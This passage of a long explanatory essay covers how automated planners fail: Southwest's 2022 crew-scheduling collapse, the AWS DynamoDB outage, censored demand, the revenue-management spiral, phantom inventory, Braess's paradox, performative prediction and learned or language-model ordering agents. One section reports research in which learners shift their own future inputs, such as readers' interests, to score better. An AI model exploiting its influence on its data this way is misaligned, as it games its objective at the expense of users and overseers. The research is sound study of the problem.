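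Both accounts come from interested parties, since Jordan was defending his company and the union bargains with it. They also disagree less than they seem to. The storm was the trigger, as Jordan said, but software can work as designed and still prolong a crisis if it wasn't designed to handle the problems that a long backlog creates. Transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg pointed out in a letter to Jordan that other airlines hit by the same storm recovered fairly quickly, so the weather alone cannot explain why Southwest took until 30 December to recover.

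Other airlines also used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, according to Murray, who attributed the difference to Southwest's outdated practices and patchwork of systems. In Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, a questioner recalled Southwest's statement that other airlines had not closed this software gap either, and suggested that the scale of Southwest's problems exposed it. Watterson replied that the gap appeared because so many cancellations came close to departure. Both explanations could be true. Software that cannot repair the part of a schedule that has already passed does little harm to an airline that keeps up with its repairs, and poor coordination between programs makes it harder to keep up.

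The pattern also fits Farahbakhsh and colleagues' account. The Baker's changes to the flight schedule broke crew assignments, and flights without crews forced further changes to the flight schedule. However, Southwest has not published an hourly count of unrepaired crew schedules, so we cannot tell when the backlog became unrecoverable.

Flight records cannot fill that gap. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to infer how the disruption spread among Southwest's four busiest airports. Its model estimates hidden factors such as runway delays and the number of spare aircraft overnight, but it does not include crews, so it cannot be used to test the explanation that Murray and Watterson largely agree on.

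The government's penalty does not settle the question either. In December 2023 the US Department of Transportation imposed a record civil penalty of $140 million on Southwest for overwhelmed phone lines, late notices to passengers, and late or improper refunds. The department's *Consent Order* (2023) closed an investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding, and Southwest denied breaking any law. The order's figure of more than 16,900 flights is slightly above Murray's, but it includes significantly delayed flights and covers the period up to 2 January.

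Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty to the Treasury, and the rest was credit for compensating passengers. Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the cash as credit for the $112.4 million Southwest had spent on its operations centre, including optimizers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Southwest had risen to third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and flights completed, from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributed the improvement to the investment, although rankings also depend on the weather and rivals' performance.

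### A deleted plan at Amazon

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces a single late plan from start to finish in a computing outage in October 2025, which the public record on Southwest does not do. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory.

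Amazon keeps these directory entries current with two programs. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers, and regularly issues a plan listing which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans independently, so one can continue if another fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

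Late on 19 October, one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. While it worked through an old plan, the Planner issued many newer ones. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the newest, then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied. At about the same time, the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct earlier but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it all the addresses for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region.

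From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find the database. The Planner's later plans could not repair the damage, because the deletion had left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply them. Engineers had to restore the directory themselves, and they finished by 2:25 a.m.

The fault that started the outage was over, but another system collapsed while recovering. Amazon's DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server, a record that expires unless the manager checks the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been running out since 11:48 p.m. Amazon cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

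When the database came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the manager kept queuing retries without making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the directory was back, every server had a lease again.

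Amazon was managing servers and Southwest was managing people, but both had deadlines for their repairs. A lease had to be in place before the attempt timed out, and a crew schedule had to be correct before the next assignment began. Once repairs wait in the queue longer than the time allowed, much of the system's effort goes into repairs that come too late, and each failed repair creates more work, whatever the queue contains. Brooker (2021) made a related point in objecting that the paper by Bronson and colleagues overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

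Amazon could empty a queue by restarting a machine, but clearing Southwest's list of repairs would have left its pilots in the wrong cities.

### Resetting, slowing down and switching off

A reset removes the backlog instead of working through it. If the crew desk could drop its 463 waiting changes, it could again make 60 repairs an hour, with only 40 coming in. Huang and colleagues found that operators had directly reduced the load, for example by dropping requests, in more than 55% of the failures they studied. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that in many reports only drastic measures, such as a restart, ended the failure.

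Southwest's reset worked, but it may have been larger than necessary. Watterson cited the smooth return to a full schedule as proof that it had succeeded. Murray said that the airline "cut with an axe", cancelling flights it believed had no crew, although nearly all of them had a captain and a first officer assigned. These cancellations separated still more crews from their planes. With accurate crew records, Southwest could probably have achieved the same result with fewer cancellations.

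Limiting how fast automation may act can prevent a mistaken reading from doing much damage. Amazon needed such a limit later on 20 October. The lease manager's collapse had delayed network settings for new machines. Automatic health checks tested some of these healthy machines before their settings arrived and marked them as failed. The machines left service, passed the next check and returned. This repeated switching overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity.

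Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its traffic. If faulty checks report that 60 are broken and the software removes them all, the remaining 40 cannot carry the load. If the software may remove only 20 before a person investigates, 80 stay in service and customers notice nothing. The limit does harm when the checks are right. If 60 servers really are broken, 40 of the 80 still in service do not work, and half of all requests fail.

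After the outage, Amazon announced such a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. It also planned to make another system accept work more slowly as its queue grows. Freezing the first weeks of a production plan similarly limits how quickly the software can change orders to a supplier.

Cancelling flights a day ahead slows the arrival of changes and gives an airline's schedulers time to rearrange crews. Southwest normally does this before a storm, but in December 2022 the weather was worse than forecast and coordination between departments broke down. The airline has since set up a warning system for operational trouble and arranged for extra staff to step in at the first sign of a backlog. It also planned to give more weight to crew data when choosing which flights to cancel, CIO Dive reported. An upgrade to the crew software was due in February 2023, according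 to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Southwest Airlines says a fix is coming as Senators skewer carrier* (2023).

The crudest remedy is to switch the automation off. Amazon's engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. on 20 October, and this brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They turned failover on again four and a half hours later. Amazon also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against wrong plans.

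Turning off the automation works when the last good plan stays usable for a while. A directory entry remains correct as long as the machines it points to keep running, so engineers can do without the automation for some time, making any urgent changes themselves. A crew schedule, however, goes out of date within hours. By the time Southwest's schedulers had to work without automation, the backlog was too large to clear by hand.

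It is better to find out beforehand how large a disturbance a system can survive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing formulas, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable. Amazon already tested its lease manager at large scale, and after the outage it decided to also test the manager's recovery process.

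## How plans distort the data they rely on

Southwest's crew records became inaccurate because schedulers couldn't update them as fast as events changed. A planning system can also distort its own data during normal operations, because its decisions determine what it records.

A shop starts by putting out 10 kilos of cherries each morning and throws away whatever is left at closing time. Customers want 8 kilos one day and 12 the next. The ordering software records only sales, and every two days it resets the daily stock to the average of the last two days' sales. In the first two days the shop sells 8 kilos and then 10, because it runs out, so the software cuts the stock to 9. The next two days bring sales of 8 and 9, and the stock falls to 8.5. The gap between the stock and 8 kilos halves with each reset, so the stock settles at 8 kilos, although customers want 10 on average.

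Statisticians call the demand in such records censored. A sold-out day shows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Recorded sales can never exceed the stock, so their average can't either, and this rule can lower the stock but never raise it. If a late truck left the shop with 5 kilos a day for two days, the software would order 5 from then on. The figures would look excellent, with no waste and a correct forecast every day, but they would leave out the customers who went home without cherries.

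Safety stock can reverse the decline. If the shop stocked 2 kilos more than the average, the stock would rise from 10 to 11, then 11.5, and level off at 12, where the shop records all of its demand. But software often calculates safety stock from the variability of recorded sales, and censoring lowers that too. If the safety stock is $k$ standard deviations of recorded sales, each review multiplies the stock's distance from 8 by $(1+k)/2$ for as long as the shop keeps selling out on busy days. The tomato warehouse's $k$ of 1.64 would make the cherry stock grow again, while any value below 1 would let it keep shrinking toward 8. With normally distributed demand, a $k$ of 1 covers about 84% of days, and a shop may well aim lower for fruit that spoils overnight. The shop would do better to record when the cherries ran out and estimate how many more it could have sold.

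### Cheap seats and falling forecasts

Airlines use revenue management software to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. With two fares, the software holds back a number of seats, called the protection level, for passengers who will pay the higher one. The standard method, Littlewood's rule, protects one more seat as long as the high fare, multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at that fare, exceeds the low fare. If $f_1$ is the high fare and $f_2$ the low one, the protection level $\ell$ satisfies

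$$P(\text{high-fare demand} \le \ell) = 1 - \frac{f_2}{f_1}$$

The rule assumes that high-fare demand is fixed and that past sales reveal it. But many passengers who would pay the high fare buy a cheap ticket when they can. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes the resulting cycle. When cheap seats are available, fewer people buy expensive ones. The software then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand and protects fewer seats on the next flight, which puts more cheap seats on sale.

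*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis, works through a simple case. A plane has 60 seats, and every flight attracts 50 passengers who would all pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The software starts with the best possible protection level, then applies Littlewood's rule to the high-fare demand it has observed on all flights so far.

| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at 400 | Sold at 100 | Revenue |
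|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| From 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Revenue falls by 75% even though the passengers never change. The decline slows because the software gives every past flight equal weight, so old observations keep the forecast high. If it used only the latest flight, revenue would reach its lowest point on the sixth flight.

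The spiral in this example depends on the plane having spare seats. With 70 passengers for 60 seats, the same procedure would raise the protection level until the airline sold every seat at the high fare. With exactly 60 passengers, the level would stay where it started. With other forecasting methods, the spiral depends on other conditions. The problem comes from a wrong assumption about customers and repeated updates on data shaped by that assumption. It doesn't require censoring, since the software in the example observes every request for a high-fare seat.

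Updating a wrong model with new data can be worse than leaving it alone. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a 2004 conference paper by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, simulates a 100-seat flight on which the low fare was 70% of the high one. The best policy was to reserve 95 seats for high-fare customers. The airline's mistaken model, used once, would have reserved 70, which is too few but tolerable. When the airline kept correcting the model with actual high-fare sales, the number of reserved seats fell to the worst possible value.

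These results come from mathematics and simulation. Kleywegt and colleagues say that some practitioners know about the effect, but they don't estimate what it has cost real airlines. The effect is also not trivial to fix. Eijken simulated a standard method adapted to allow for passengers who switch fares, and found that it weakened the spiral without removing it.

### Stock that exists only in the records

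The cherry shop and the airline at least record their sales correctly, but stock records are often wrong because of theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and mistakes at the till.

Suppose a shop's record shows 6 jars of mustard, but thieves have taken them all. The software reorders when the record falls to 4. Nobody can buy mustard from an empty shelf, so the record stays at 6 and the software never reorders. Researchers call this inventory freezing, and they call the missing jars phantom inventory. If the thieves had taken only 3 jars, the record would have reached 4 with one real jar left, and the software would still have reordered, though late. Freezing requires an error larger than the reorder level. It can also get harder to escape over time, because weeks without sales lower the forecast and with it the reorder level. The opposite error, a record that is too low, makes the shop buy stock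 it doesn't need but leaves the shelf full.

*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. The average error was five units, about a third of what was typically on the shelf. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) checked about 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain and also found errors in about 65% of records. Where a record overstated the stock, the median error was three units.

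A wrong record matters only if it reduces sales, and estimates of that loss vary a lot. In a simulation, DeHoratius and Raman estimated the loss from frozen items at about 1% of sales, and they suspected that the true figure was higher. *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, a study for the retail industry group ECR Community, found that sales grew by 4–8% after retailers corrected their records. Rekik and colleagues compared a pair of matched stores and found that a full stock count raised sales by about 11% over the next two months.

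The 11% increase in sales comes from comparing one pair of stores, so other differences between them could account for part of it. A team also tidied the shop floor and back room before the count, which may have helped sales by itself. But the whole increase came from products whose records had overstated the stock. Tidying should have helped other products too, which suggests that correcting the records caused the increase.

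Software can help find phantom stock in its own records. Cardiff University (2026) reports on a model that researchers developed with 1.3 million audit observations from six grocers. The model uses data that retailers already collect, and it flags more than 80% of phantom cases before they cause significant losses. Someone still has to check the shelf, and correcting the records can introduce new errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility in which about 80% of discrepancies came from the procedures for correcting discrepancies.

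### A shortcut that everyone takes

A mistaken stock record mainly hurts the shop that keeps it, but a navigation app changes conditions for every driver on the road, including those who don't use it.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey slower even though each driver picks the fastest route. In one example, 4,000 commuters drive from a suburb to a city by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

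The city then opens a shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and it takes almost no time to drive. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one. Everyone therefore takes both narrow roads, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A single driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

The city would do best to let only 500 drivers use the shortcut. Their trip would take 45 minutes and everyone else's 67.5, for an average about 20 seconds shorter than before the shortcut opened. But each of the other 3,500 drivers would gain by switching, and Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* that a navigation service cannot make them stay off the shortcut. An app can even make matters worse by telling drivers about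 a shortcut that most of them would never have found.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road cannot lengthen journeys by more than a third once drivers have settled on their routes. Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) reproduced the paradox under more realistic conditions in *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*. They simulated individual cars on a small grid of junctions with stop signs, where an added path lengthened the average trip and let no more cars through. Outside simulations, traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, and congestion eased in part of Manhattan when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990. Some drivers may have stayed at home, though, so these cases don't measure the effect cleanly.

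Cornacchia and colleagues measured what happens as more drivers take the same advice, though they did not test Braess's paradox itself. They simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, and raised the share of drivers who followed a navigation service from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. The remaining drivers chose routes from a rough knowledge of the city. At full adoption, traffic used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome.

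Carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with congestion, followed a less regular pattern. In heavy traffic, emissions fell when a modest share of drivers used an app. At high adoption in Rome, four of the six services raised emissions by 0.5% to 9.1% compared with no app use. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. The services sent Rome's drivers onto main roads that were already busy, while Milan's main roads had spare capacity. The simulation based routes on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so it doesn't account for an app's ability to redirect drivers once a jam has formed.

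Other simulations are more favourable to navigation apps. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that users of Google Maps in a simulated Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time, but that figure does not include other drivers. The survey also describes a simulation of Los Angeles in which average travel times fell for traffic as a whole. These mixed results are largely consistent with a mathematical model in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), in which apps are likely to raise average travel time only when many drivers have one and most of them follow its recommendations.

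### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. A predictive model with parameters $\theta$ leads to decisions, and the decisions produce data with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The owner then retrains the model on those data and uses it again. A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model back:

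$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and $Z$ is a data point. A performatively optimal model has the smallest loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The formulas differ only in the data. Retraining compares candidate models on existing data, whereas the optimum accounts for the different data each candidate would produce.

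Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to a retailer that forecasts which new products will succeed and gives the likely ones more shelf space. Suppose a group of these products would succeed 70% of the time with ordinary space, and the extra space raises that rate by 2 points for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% then produces a success rate of 74%. After retraining, the forecast is 74% and the success rate is 74.8%. With further retraining, both converge to the stable point of 75%.

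But a forecast of 83% would have a smaller average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188 at the stable point. This forecast is too optimistic, since only about 77% of the products would then succeed. But it also leads to more shelf space for them, which makes their success more certain and so easier to predict.

A stable point may not exist. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and fill it otherwise. A forecast of 0% causes a jam, so retraining raises the forecast to 100%. Drivers then avoid the road, and retraining returns the forecast to 0%. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example, in which the forecasts alternate forever. The best forecast is always 50%, even though drivers respond to it by avoiding the road, so no jam occurs.

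Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves at a minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges when this ratio is below 1. In the retailer's case, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart without such conditions.

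An optimal model can still be bad for its owner, because "optimal" here means only that the model's loss is as low as possible. If the shop forecasts sales of 8 kilos of cherries, the forecast error is zero, so the forecast is both stable and optimal. The same is true of a forecast of 5 kilos, or of zero, which leaves the shelf empty.

### Learners that profit from shifting their data

A forecaster that retrains in the ordinary way stops at 75%, even though its error would be smaller at 83%. It influences which products succeed, but it does not choose its forecasts in order to have that influence. Similarly, the cherry software causes shortages, though nothing in its calculation favours them. A learner that moved on to 83% would be exploiting its effect on the world, which is much closer to pursuing a goal.

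Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learners change their own future inputs to score better. In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a program that always cooperates does better than one that always defects. But the training counts only the current round's points, so the program should learn to defect. With ordinary training, it did so in almost every run.

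The team then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine learning systems. It trains many copies of a program in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, slightly varying their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. Copies that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves by the time the method compared scores, so more of them survived.

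A prediction task gave a similar result. The best guess for each of two random numbers was always zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training led to guesses near zero, while population-based training could produce programs whose guesses increased the current error but reduced later error.

Optimizing over a single period does not guarantee that a learner will ignore its influence on later data. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in 3 of 5 runs, although it counted only the current reward and had no tuning method on top. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high. It therefore credited cooperation with points that were due to its move in the previous round.

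Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site. Readers grew more interested in whatever topic the site showed them, and those who liked the top story came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused more change only above 60% accuracy. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't be used to estimate their strength on real sites, but it does show that changing the training method alone can increase them.

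To fix this, the team rotated the programs among copies of the environment, so that a competitor received the benefits of each program's last move. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work on the news site.

Companies can create the same kind of selection without machine learning. A grocery chain might try out several ordering programs for a few months and keep the one whose forecasts come closest to sales. A program that orders and forecasts 5 kilos of cherries a day has no error if the shop always sells all 5. If demand alternates between 8 and 12 kilos, a program that stocks 12 and correctly forecasts the average of 10 is off by 2 kilos every day. The chain would keep the program that runs out of cherries, unless it compared profits or tested the programs on records from shops that had never run out.

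## Planners that learn, from reinforcement learning to language-model agents

A grocery chain that tries several ordering programs and keeps the one that scores best is using a crude form of learning. Reinforcement learning is more refined and adjusts a program step by step so that decisions followed by good results become more likely. Alibaba now uses it to order stock for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Researchers have also used language models that were not trained for the job to place orders and sometimes to run whole shops.

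### Training an ordering policy on results

Engineers start with records of past demand and a neural network, a formula with very many adjustable weights. A simulator replays the records day by day. For each day, the network takes the stock, the goods on order and the forecasts as input and outputs an order. The simulator adds the delivered goods to the stock, subtracts that day's demand and adds up the costs. The training program then shifts the weights in a direction that should lower the total cost, and the replay starts again.

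An engineer can explain the tomato formula's order of 100 cases by pointing to the target of 360. For a learned policy, people choose the costs, the data and the general shape of the network, but nobody writes down what it should order in a given situation. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, trained one policy in a simulator where every order arrived in full, and another where suppliers often sent only part of an order. The policy trained on short deliveries placed larger orders, especially for products whose suppliers tended to deliver less than ordered. To a supplier, this would look like the shortage gaming that Lee and colleagues described, although the simulator contains no rival buyers.

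The replay assumes that a retailer's orders do not affect how much its suppliers have available. Like the order-up-to rule, the training therefore ignores the costs that erratic orders impose on suppliers.

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe how Alibaba made such a policy easier to train and interpret. The network returns a target instead of an order, and a fixed line of code does the rest:

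$$\text{order} = \max(\text{learned target} - \text{stock and goods on order},\ 0)$$

This is the order-up-to rule with a learned target. The target is a weighted sum of past demand, forecasts and a constant, and the network chooses the weights. In a test on the records of 5,000 products, removing this structure but keeping the training method raised the share of days out of stock by 10 percentage points and the time goods were kept by about six days. Alibaba's structure does not guarantee order-up-to behavior, because the network also receives the stock level as an input and could in principle learn to cancel the subtraction of stock from the target. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) also builds known features of good policies into Amazon's learned ordering.

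When a product sells out, Alibaba uses the time it ran out to estimate the missed demand, which is the correction the cherry shop needed.

### Trials at three retailers

Andaz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran three trials at "a large e-retailer". Each lasted several months, covered thousands of products and compared a learned policy with the retailer's existing order-up-to rule.

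| Change against the existing rule | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not significant |
| Sales | not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The policy in trial 1 trained in the simulator where every order arrived in full. It ordered 31% more, yet stock fell and sales did not change, so most of the extra units probably never arrived. The policies in the later trials trained with short deliveries, and they earned more than the old rule. The reward is revenue minus purchase costs, with later money counting for less. It leaves out storage costs, so it understates the cost of the 11% rise in stock.

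At the Chinese retailer JD.com, a learned policy placed the orders for 331 snack products in September 2025. Managers had chosen products for which staff rarely changed the automatic orders, and researchers matched these with similar products still under the old system. *ORPR* (2025) reports that the chosen products had 30% lower holding costs than the matched ones and were in stock slightly more often. But the chosen products had already been cheaper to hold a year earlier. Over that year, holding costs rose by 3.7% for the chosen products and by 22% for the others, which suggests the policy reduced holding costs by about 15%.

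Alibaba's first trial has a similar weakness, because it used products chosen for doing badly, and such products tend to improve anyway. In July 2024 the company tried its policy on 10% of its imported products, and the time they spent in stock fell by 9.5 days more than for other imports. The gains were much smaller in April 2025, when Alibaba extended the policy to all imports and 87% of domestic products. Compared with a simulation of what the old system would have done that month, the learned policy kept imports in stock for one day less and domestic goods for two days less, without products running out more often. Xie and colleagues put the annual saving in the cost of capital at 13.3 million yuan, or less than $2 million.

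By October 2025 the policy covered all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform. These results show that a learned policy can do better than a well-maintained rule on the retailer's own measures. They do not include week-to-week variation in orders, so it is unclear whether learning reduces or worsens the bullwhip effect.

### Language models in the beer game

A language model can place an order without special training by reading a description of the situation and replying with a number. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four positions of the beer game. They gave each agent its costs, stock, unfilled orders and latest incoming order, and instructed it to minimize costs, but did not give it an ordering rule.

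Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, using the same customers and instructions every time. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of total cost as a share of the mean.

| Model | Mean cost | Costliest run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

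The paper's headline result, costs up to 80% lower than student teams' costs, comes from a 20-week version of the game. The best setup's cost averaged 652, compared with 3,207 for 11 teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The model behind this result is named as Qwen-3 4B in the text but Qwen2.5 3B in the detailed results.

A few teams with very high costs raise the students' average, even though Long and colleagues excluded one team whose cost reached 208,920. Five teams finished below 1,100 and four above 4,700. The median team's cost was 1,735. The best setup's cost was 62% lower than that, and the best team came within 7% of the best setup. In the 25-week game, the median cost of the six student teams was about 3,500, lower than the average costs of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

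The student teams' costs varied even more than the models' did, but each team had different people, while each model played an identical game every time. A firm that tested such a model once could see a cost of 2,000 and then pay 8,000 for the same task.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues instead look at one week and one position, and ask how much the order differs between repeated games. If $q_{k,t}^{(r)}$ is the order of firm $k$ in week $t$ of run $r$, the quantity of interest is the variance across runs:

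$$\sigma^2_{k,t} = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\big)$$

Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance, either from one firm to the next up the chain or from one week to the next within a firm. In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences widened as the weeks passed.

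When demand also changes between runs, order variance has two sources, which the law of total variance separates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big)}_{\text{demand}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid D)\big]}_{\text{decisions}}$$

Suppose demand is low or high with equal probability. The factory orders 10 cases on average when demand is low and 20 when it is high, but each order is randomly 2 cases above or below that average. The variance in orders is then 29, of which the demand part is 25 and the decision part is 4. Better forecasts and shared sales figures mainly reduce the demand part.

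Long and colleagues had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week in every run, so that any variation in orders between runs came from the models' own decisions and their after-effects. Orders still varied, a little at the retailer and much more further up the chain and later in the game.

This can happen when firms follow an order-up-to rule with a small random error in the target. If the target is one case too high this week, the firm orders an extra case now and one fewer next week. The supplier treats both orders as signs of a change in demand. Suppose each firm aims to cover three weeks of forecast demand, and its forecast gives a 20% weight to the latest order it received. Under Long and colleagues' formula, each stage then multiplies the variance it receives by at least 2.6. If the target errors have a standard deviation of one case at each of the four firms, the factory's orders have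 a standard deviation of at least 7.5 cases, even though customers never change what they buy. Language models may not follow this rule, but the calculation shows that small errors can be enough to cause large swings in orders.

### Votes, budgets and training

A common way to make a language model's output more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme.

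They conclude that the trouble lies in the models' ordering policy, which overreacts to unfilled orders and neglects goods on the way, as Sterman's players did. Voting over repeated samples finds a model's most common answer, even when that answer is bad. When two answers are almost equally common, the vote can also go either way. If a model prefers an order of 20 cases 52% of the time and 40 cases otherwise, a vote of 100 samples still picks 40 about three times in ten. Two runs of the same game whose votes differ will then have different stocks, so the models face different questions the following week.

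Long and colleagues got better results by capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, the cap lowered the mean cost by 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and it cut the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The cap blocks a huge order, whatever the reason, before the next firm up the chain can mistake it for demand. But setting the cap requires knowing total demand, which a real firm can only estimate. If the estimate is too low, the cap will also block orders that the firm needs.

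Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. But when the agents also received five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, the more advanced models did worse than with that week's figure alone.

Training brought the largest improvement. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games with random demand, and the training made an order more likely if it led to lower later costs than other orders in the same position and week. On the standard game, the mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. Variation between runs halved to 13%, and no order reached 100 cases.

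Long and colleagues then trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs. These four models did worse than the untrained one, and extreme orders returned in the later weeks. The paper presents this as evidence that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole chain. However, the successful training had also scored each order by the costs of the firm that placed it, because this worked better than scoring by total cost. It differed in that a single model learned from the experience of all four positions, so shared experience is a more likely explanation for the better results than a shared goal.

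### Steadier than people, on average

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They had DeepSeek and GPT models play a 20-week version of the game in which customer demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases. The models produced a clear bullwhip effect, as people do, but Jiang and colleagues describe the models' decisions as notably less erratic than people's.

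The main measure was how much orders varied within a game. Without shared stock data, the average variance was between 29 and 58 for the four groups of models, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two earlier experiments with people. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 for people, so most of the gap in averages comes from a few people who placed very large orders. Sharing stock data lowered the variance in all four groups of models.

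The two studies are compatible, because models can avoid the most extreme orders that people place and still order differently each time they play the same game. Neither result makes language models the obvious choice for this task, since a simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect in Jiang and colleagues' version of the game.

### Prices that punish undercutting

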